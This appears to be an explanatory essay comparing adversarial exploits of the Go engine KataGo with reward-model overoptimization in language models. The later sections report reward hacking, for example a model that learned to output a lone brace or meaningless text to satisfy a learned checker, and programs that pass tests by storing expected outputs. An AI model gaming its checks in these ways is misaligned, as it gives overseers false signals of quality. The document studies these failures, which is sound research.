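Search clearly helps KataGo, but the adversary adapted. The earlier version had trained against at most 256 visits, while the final version had trained against up to 131,072. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture was 6.4 in 25 wins against weaker search and 8.4 in 25 wins by the final version against 10 million visits. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move after 1 billion visits.

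KataGo can miss a capture only eight moves away, even though it searches millions of positions, because its value network scores nearly every position before the capture as safe. The search therefore rarely follows the attacker's moves, which look pointless. If the capture takes four correct moves by the attacker, and the search gives each of them one visit in 30, only one visit in 810,000 follows the whole line. Even then, the result has to outweigh many earlier scores in the average.

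KataGo's corrections during the search help little here, because the scores below a position are usually as wrong as its own.

### Wu's hypothesis

In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu, posting as lightvector, suggested that the network has learned a shortcut for judging whether a group is safe. In his simplified description, the network starts somewhere on the group, follows the stones in every direction until they end, and adds up the liberties and eyes along the way. A large ring of stones has no end, so the network keeps going round it and counts the same liberties repeatedly.

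Suppose a ring has 6 liberties and the group surrounding it has 10. If each side can survive only by capturing the other, the ring will normally lose the race. A network that counts the ring's liberties three times gets 18 and scores the ring as the winner.

Wu estimated that the shortcut works on more than 99.9% of positions in natural games. Large rings are rare in self-play, and those that occur are often safe for other reasons, so training rarely penalizes the shortcut.

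A related shape, the two-headed dragon, also confuses people. As a rule of thumb, players treat an eye as false, meaning that it won't protect the group, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. In a two-headed dragon, the group forms a loop and has two eyes that look false under this rule but keep it alive. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that people usually understand the exception quickly once someone explains it, but that a network seems to need many examples.

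Wang and colleagues found evidence that the ring itself causes the misjudgment. In a position from a real game, they changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring. This altered the true score by at most one point and left the best moves the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The difference was concentrated in a few channels of one layer of the network, and later training on cyclic positions changed the same channels.

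That evidence fits Wu's account, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties repeatedly. Wu described the shortcut as something he believes, and he said in the interview that people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

### The gift attack

Some successful attacks don't use a ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary that beat a December 2023 KataGo network in 91% of games at 512 visits. Training the adversary took 6% as much computation as training the network.

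This adversary depends on the superko rule, which forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones in a sequence that relies on capturing one back. But the superko rule forbids that recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. Tseng and colleagues called this a gift because KataGo did not need to offer the two stones and would have gained nothing even without the superko rule.

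KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. But Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the version of the rule. His best guess is that the network has learned to ignore a rule that almost never matters. Similar shapes come up fairly often in ordinary games, where they are usually harmless.

The gift attack exploits a mistake only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than the mistake that cyclic attacks exploit. If the refutation takes two moves, and each gets one in 30 of the visits to the position before it, one visit in 900 reaches the refutation. The gift attack loses effectiveness faster than the cyclic attacks as KataGo searches more.

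### What KataGo's own search contributes

In both attacks, the opponent causes the engine's error. The programs Berliner described favored lines that hid a loss, but KataGo's search doesn't normally lead to large rings. Professionals and amateurs had used the engine since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before them. The win rates in their table measure how reliably a specialized opponent can induce the error, not how many ordinary games KataGo loses because of it.

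The adversary is very good at setting up the ring. The researchers examined ten games that it lost, and it had set up a ring, or a ring missing one stone, in all of them. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it made a mistake.

KataGo's search still contributes to the loss. Building the ring can be sensible, and in one of Pelrine's games, closing it was KataGo's best move. The fatal mistake comes later, when KataGo has to choose between protecting the ring and playing somewhere else. If the network scores the position at 99% either way, the search finds almost no advantage in protecting the ring. A small difference elsewhere on the board can then decide the move, even though only one of the options wins the game.

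A weaker player may survive an attack by accident. As the adversary's training progressed, its win rate fell against one early KataGo network, although it kept improving against later ones. Pelrine's analysis suggests that the early network made more defensive moves when it was far ahead, including many it didn't need, and that some of them happened to save the group even though the network was no better at recognizing the danger.

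### Adding cyclic positions to training

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions taken from the cyclic attack. He spent hours adding variations by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original adversary won 5.9% of games against a KataGo network without search and none of 400 games against the same network with search.

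Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it began winning again. Wu's project later added more positions, including ones found by online players and ones from new attacks, but Tseng and colleagues trained further adversaries that beat the updated networks:

| KataGo network | Visits | Wins for an adversary trained to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
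| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The 27% figure comes from the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. All five results are for cyclic attacks. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network used a larger, more elongated ring than the original.

Each network in the table faced a different adversary with a different amount of training, so the table doesn't show that KataGo became easier to beat between 2023 and 2024. The added positions did increase the computation needed for an attack. The adversary for the May 2023 network needed about 1,155 days of computation on a single graphics processor, on top of its original training, to win 47% of games. Its win rate against the old network fell from 97% to 56%.

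Wu has pointed out that there are many kinds of cyclic position. The rings vary in size, in the number and shape of their eyes, and in the liberties of every group involved. An adversary needs only one kind that KataGo misjudges and gains little by finding others, so training KataGo on that kind may leave its errors in many others uncorrected.

### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues tried to cover more of these variations over nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. When training KataGo, they had it play 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ability to play normal Go.

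Each version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against, winning more than 95% of games when it searched 256 positions per move. It usually kept beating older adversaries too. But the last adversary, trained against the final version of KataGo, won 90% of games, and still won 42% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Training this adversary took 26% as much computation as training KataGo.

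The researchers also trained a new adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds, using less than 5% of the computation spent on training the defender. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Repeated training therefore gave KataGo some protection against a new attack trained with little computation, provided that KataGo searched enough. It gave much less protection against an adversary with more training.

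Both adversaries used variations on the cyclic attack. The variations are so similar that a human player would find them about equally easy to defend against. KataGo's network was less able to apply what it had learned about one variation to another.

The attack phases also used 18 times as much computation as the defence phases. KataGo needed fairly little computation to learn to beat a fixed adversary, so a faster way of finding new attacks might allow many more rounds. Tseng and colleagues suggest this as one route to a stronger defence. Another is to train with a varied population of opponents.

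### Changing the network

The Go engines that people had beaten with cyclic attacks probably all used convolutional networks. Each convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring points, so it takes many layers for information to cross the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging groups that fails on large ones.

A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go engine with this kind of network from self-play alone. They estimated that it was as strong as the best human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

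The new transformer-based engine had the same weakness. An adversary trained to beat it won 78% of games when the engine used 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Even those few wins are very unlikely to have come from good play, because this adversary loses to human beginners. The result shows that the weakness does not require convolution. Self-play training remains a likely cause, although the cause could also be something more general about how neural networks learn.

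A network that combined convolutional and transformer layers did better in a narrower test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested it on cyclic positions from 24 of the earlier games, and the adversary's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. But the test used existing positions and an existing adversary. KataGo had also learned to beat the original adversary, but then lost to newly trained ones.

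### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's public training run was still active in 2026. Its website announced strong new networks in March and April, and by July the run had produced more than 95 million training games. KataGo then released networks based on transformers. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights but gives no results for cyclic groups. Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo's official networks only up to the one from May 2024, so their results don't show how well the new networks would resist a new adversary.

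In the Go Magic interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many combinations to cover with examples and the network will still misjudge some of them.

People can also beat KataGo without a cyclic attack if they start with an advantage. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap (two extra stones on the board at the start). 강성전 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reported that Shin lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move by KataGo, then won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. He apparently won with ordinary strong play. Pelrine, by contrast, used the cyclic attack to beat the KataGo bot on the Go server even after giving it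 a nine-stone handicap.

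## Language models optimized against reward models, 2022–2026

A language model can answer a question in many ways, and no set of rules determines how good each answer is. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then search for answers it scores highly. The reward model plays the same role as a game engine's evaluation function, and enough search can exploit its errors too.

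### From human comparisons to a score

People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number, and training adjusts it until preferred answers tend to get higher scores. In the standard formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points means 95%.

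Developers maximize the reward model's score in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score, much as a one-ply engine picks from n moves. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes many answers during training, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. After training, it writes one answer at a time without using the reward model.

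Both methods move the model away from its original behaviour, and researchers measure the distance by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the answers the optimized model writes, of the natural logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. If every answer the model writes has become ten times as likely as before, the KL divergence is 2.3. Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, because the reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data.

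### The true score rises and then falls

Measuring how far optimization can go before it does harm requires the true quality of many thousands of answers, and asking people would have cost too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as the better one. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of these labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy while tracking both the proxy and gold scores.

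The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the change in the gold score:

- Best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Under the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

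Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. The gold scores of models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. Stopping training early would have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

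The optimizer's curse alone would not produce these curves. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. Go engines similarly misjudge large rings of stones because their training games rarely included them.

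The gold model is itself a learned approximation of human judgement, so the experiment measures only the gap between two models. People's ratings can also differ from what they want, which would add a further gap.

The same pattern appears in methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the true score and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted its results well.

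### The arithmetic of best-of-n

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n. In the derivation, an answer's rank u is the share of the model's answers that score lower. A single sampled answer is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n answers has rank u with density n × u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of new to old probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over best-of-n answers. Since log u averages −1/n for those answers, the result is log n − (n − 1)/n.

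| Answers (n) | KL divergence | d |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

Going from 16 answers to 1,000 takes about 60 times as much computation but only triples the KL divergence. Whether sampling more answers can erase the whole gain in practice therefore depends on where the true score peaks. On the fitted curve, a score that peaks at 16 answers returns to its starting value at about 4,200, which is easy to reach, while one that peaks at 1,000 returns to it at about 50 billion, which is almost impossible to reach.

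Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives an upper bound on the KL divergence rather than its exact value. If a model gives only two answers, one good and one bad, with equal probability, then with enough samples best-of-n almost always returns the good one, which at most doubles that answer's probability. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice in n attempts, as with long answers.

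### When errors have heavy tails

The amount of true value that optimization gains depends on how often very large errors occur. Under a normal distribution, errors of ten standard deviations practically never happen. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential function as the error grows, so extreme errors are rare but not negligible.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if such errors give the score heavy tails, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, so that one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. If training raises that share to one in 1,000, the average score rises by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. If training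 instead produces errors above a million in one answer in a million, the average score rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00003. In both cases the answers are no better on average, and a KL penalty barely discourages the change.

If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average score by 1.5 through errors alone would require a KL divergence of at least 1.1. Kwa and colleagues also proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty lets the true value rise without limit, provided better answers always exist.

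They then examined two open reward models. The scores looked light-tailed in most tests, with one ambiguous case. A search for word sequences with extreme scores found none high enough to cause the problem. This suggests the errors are light-tailed too, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

The fall in the gold score in the 2022 experiments is odd if reward models have light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments depended on true value. In their example, true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with a true value between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the model scores all the others perfectly. The errors average zero at every true value, but the very highest scores still go to mediocre answers with large errors. Under strong optimization, the true value of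 the chosen answer therefore falls back to the average.

### Best-of-n in 2025 and 2026

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on typical answers, which is a poor guide to its error on the rare answers that turn up in a large sample. A larger sample is more likely to include an answer that the reward model badly overrates, just as a wider game search is more likely to find a sacrifice that the evaluation function overrates.

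Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n can get worse once n is large enough. Their remedy limits how strongly the selection can favour answers that the original model rarely gives, and its performance does not decline as it draws more answers.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, considered that remedy too conservative, because it penalizes all unusual answers whether or not the reward model misjudges them. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its predictions are poor on unfamiliar answers, so they subtracted a multiple of the prediction error from each score. They tested this with a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on three sets of reasoning problems, and trained the second network only on problems like those in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.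 The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | Reward model, at its best n | Reward model, n = 512 | With the penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevents most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tests, the method in the last column gives the best results, and it picks the most familiar-looking answer without using the reward model's score. The reward model was such a poor guide on those tests that relying on it less improved the results. This does not show that the penalty makes the reward model's scores safe to maximize.

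A simpler remedy is to stop optimizing where the true score peaks. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, measure the true score on a sample of answers and choose n accordingly. They also use a softer rule that picks each answer with a probability that grows with its proxy score. With some of their proxies, the best choice was not to optimize at all.

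Their method relies on a theorem that the average true score has at most one turning point as n grows, whatever the relation between true and proxy scores. As stated, this is too strong. Suppose an answer is good if its proxy score is either in the top 0.001% or in the top 10% but not the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 93% of the time with 30 samples, 8% of the time with 3,000, and almost always with a million. The theorem holds if the true score rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases, which is probably common.

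More human comparisons raise the peak true gain, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain that grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Moving further from the original model stops helping once K is about as large as log M. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, picking from up to 8,192 answers. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gain when the labels had no noise, though log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. If the gain is proportional to √log M, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only 40%.

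### Tree search guided by learned verifiers

Best-of-n scores only finished answers. For problems that take many steps, a program can instead build a tree of partial solutions and use a verifier to decide which to continue. A verifier is a model trained to judge partial solutions, and a process reward model is a verifier that scores each step. In beam search, the simplest of these methods, the program generates several continuations of each partial solution, keeps the few with the highest scores and repeats.

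Wider search may discard every good path. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with simply writing many independent solutions, using two models with 7 billion parameters. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of the finished solutions was correct. These are the differences in percentage points on MATH, a set of competition problems, when a verifier that predicts the final outcome guides the search:

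| Difficulty | Search ahead by, with 1 solution | Search behind by, with 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Level 3 | 21.3 | 15.6 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 7.0 | 23.9 |
| Level 5, not in training | 1.2 | 32.8 |

In 77–89% of the failures, depending on the model and test, the search found a partial solution that could lead to the right answer, but the verifier ranked it too low to keep. However, the measure favours independent solutions because it ignores the need to pick the correct one out of 32. Beam search also tends to keep similar paths, which is a disadvantage when only one of them needs to succeed.

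*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared search methods by the accuracy of their final answers across 23 sets of mathematical problems. Choosing the solution that the verifier scored highest out of eight gave 72.7%, the best beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated far more text. At least one of the eight solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so the verifier sometimes scored a wrong solution above a correct one. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with correctness near the end of a solution, but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Tree search relies on those early scores much more than choosing among complete solutions does.

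Tree search does better with more accurate scores. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) tested the same beam search on nearly 6,000 questions with two scorers, a process reward model and perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the model that generated it. Keeping four paths instead of one raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points with the process reward model. With perplexity, one of the three models stayed level and the other two lost 5.4 and 3.9 points.

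Dalal and colleagues attribute the difference to the optimizer's curse. They assume that one candidate is right, that its true quality exceeds the others' by Δ, and that the scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. They then put the largest useful number of candidates at 1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²)), which is about 3 when Δ = σ, 8 when Δ = 2σ and 90 when Δ = 3σ.

Beyond that number, the highest-scoring wrong candidate scores higher on average than the right one. Picking the highest score is still better than picking at random. With 16 candidates and Δ equal to σ, it finds the right one about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. Independent errors of equal size can therefore make search less useful than expected without lowering accuracy. If perplexity really lowers accuracy, it must give better scores to particular kinds of wrong step, such as fluent ones. The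 evidence for a fall is also weak, because the model that lost 5.4 points had a standard error of 3.4 at the widest setting.

More recent results also depend on how similar the problems are to the verifier's training data. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that, on two tests outside the verifier's training domain, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, however, describes systems in which tree search with process rewards beat best-of-n. One of them, ReST-MCTS, also trained the language model and the verifier on what the search found, as AlphaZero does.

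### Checkers that a model can satisfy by cheating

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies of this approach, points out that such verifiers also make errors, and that training teaches the language model to exploit them.

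*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a crude exploit by a language model trained against a learned checker of mathematical answers. After about 450 rounds of training, the checker's rewards kept rising, but GPT-4o, used as an independent judge, found fewer correct answers than the rewards implied. The model had learned to output a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the checker accepted. A rule-based checker did not have this problem.

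The clearest test is *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which varied only the checker. Each run started from the same model, with a true score of 0.731, and trained it for 150 steps. Training against an exact checker raised the true score to 0.871, averaged over two runs. Training against a deliberately weakened checker lowered the true score to 0.667, while the reported score reached 0.940. One of the four kinds of flaw tested did no damage.

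Extra search does not make up for a lax filter. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) trained a model to program using its own solutions, filtered by unit tests. A strict filter with 8 attempts per problem gave results 1.8 percentage points better than a partial filter with 32. Increasing the number of attempts also widened the strict filter's lead from 2.1 points to 3.4.

### Four differences from board games

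A language model under optimization and a game engine both pick the option with the highest estimate. Four features of board games limit the damage that wrong estimates do, and other tasks share them to different degrees:

| Task | Can search reach an exact result? | Do later steps expose errors? | Does training use the true outcome? | Does anything punish a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes, near the end of a game | Often | Yes | The opponent |
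| Computer-checked proofs | Yes, when the proof is complete | Often | Yes | The proof checker |
| Programs with tests | Only for the cases tested | Sometimes | Partly | The tests, and later the users |
| Answers scored by a reward model | No | Rarely | No | Nothing, unless people rate new answers |

When a chess search reaches checkmate, the exact result replaces the estimate. Searching against a reward model never produces an exact result, because the reward model can only estimate how good a language model's answer is, even when the answer is finished.

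A computer-checked proof is close to a board game in this respect. A small program called a proof checker tests every step against the rules of logic, so a million attempts are no more likely than one to get a false proof accepted. But if a person translates a conjecture into formal language incorrectly, the model may prove something easier than the conjecture.

Software tests resemble a game engine's evaluation function less closely than reward models do. A program can pass three tests of a sorting function by storing the three expected outputs, and optimizing a model to pass tests does not favor a real solution if this one is easier to find. More attempts make it more likely that a faulty program will pass. If a test suite accepts one faulty program in 10,000, then 10,000 different faulty programs have a 63% chance of including at least one that passes.

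A deeper chess search can often correct an overrated move, and a bad step in a proof can leave a goal that no later step can prove. Best-of-n has no later steps, and Dalal and colleagues treat it as a beam search of depth one. A tree search over reasoning steps looks ahead, but its errors may go undetected because the same verifier scores the later steps and may overrate the same mistake each time. The search also takes the maximum score at every step, with no opponent's turns to offset some of the overestimation.

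AlphaZero's value network keeps learning from game results, but a reward model normally stays fixed while the language model trains against it. The nearest equivalent to self-play is to collect fresh human comparisons of the optimized model's answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement-learning curve to calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds would add b × d × log k to the gold score. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first. Even then, the new data would be people's opinions, so persuasive but wrong answers would still score highly.

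In a game, the opponent has a motive to find the engine's mistakes, because exploiting them helps it win. The reader of a chatbot's answer usually has no such motive and may not know enough to notice mistakes. But opponents expose only the mistakes they can find. Go engines kept a serious blind spot for years despite playing strong opponents, including copies of themselves.

### What the success of engines shows

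The record can be read as encouraging, because search made engines stronger than any human even though every evaluation function in this history was flawed. Chess searches rarely reached checkmate, so the programs improved mainly by comparing one estimate with another. The same happens on a smaller scale with language models, where moderate optimization against a reward model or verifier often helps. On this view, what matters most is how good the evaluator is and how strongly the search optimizes against it. Exact results help but aren't required.

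The opposing reading is that engines succeed because every position they estimate has an exact result, even when the search never reaches it. Programmers kept a change to an evaluation function if the new version won more games, and value networks learned from the results of complete games. Counting pieces works in chess because losing material tends to lose the game, as many thousands of finished games had shown. Without final results, programmers could not have known that a change had made the evaluation worse. The language-model systems that benefit most from search also fit this account, because their verifiers learned from mathematical problems with known answers.

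The experiment with exact and weakened checkers is the most direct evidence for the second reading, because only the checker differed. But it involved one small task, and the harmless flaw shows that an inexact checker can still be useful. The first reading is right that some gain is possible without exact results, but under that reading it is harder to explain how people would know when the gain had stopped. In the 2022 experiments, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score peaked, and only the gold score revealed the decline, whereas engine developers can always check for a decline by playing another match.

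### Does enough search reach the truth?

A stronger version of the optimistic case relies on the long-run guarantee behind Monte Carlo tree search that, with unlimited visits, errors in the value network would stop affecting the choice of move. On this argument, the network only saves time, and the whole system optimizes the true result.

The guarantee is correct for a finite game, but it requires an impractical number of visits. Suppose a search considers only two moves in every position and always includes the best one. A billion visits would fill that tree to a depth of about 29 plies, while AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol lasted 180 moves. Each doubling of the budget adds one ply. Filling the tree to 100 plies would take more than 10³⁰ visits, or about 160 trillion years at Stockfish's top speed of 500 million positions a second. Real searches go deeper on a few lines by ignoring most of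 the others, but they choose those lines using the same network whose errors the extra visits are supposed to correct. KataGo still chose losing moves after a billion visits in some positions from the cyclic attack.

Self-play leaves rare errors uncorrected, and a single search has far too few visits to compensate for them. This weakens the argument, although training does make it more plausible by basing each evaluation on the results of millions of games.

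When a search uses a reward model, every line ends in an answer with a learned score, so the same guarantee means only that the search approaches the highest scores the reward model will give. An unlimited search would find the answer that the reward model rates highest, even if it rates that answer highly by mistake.
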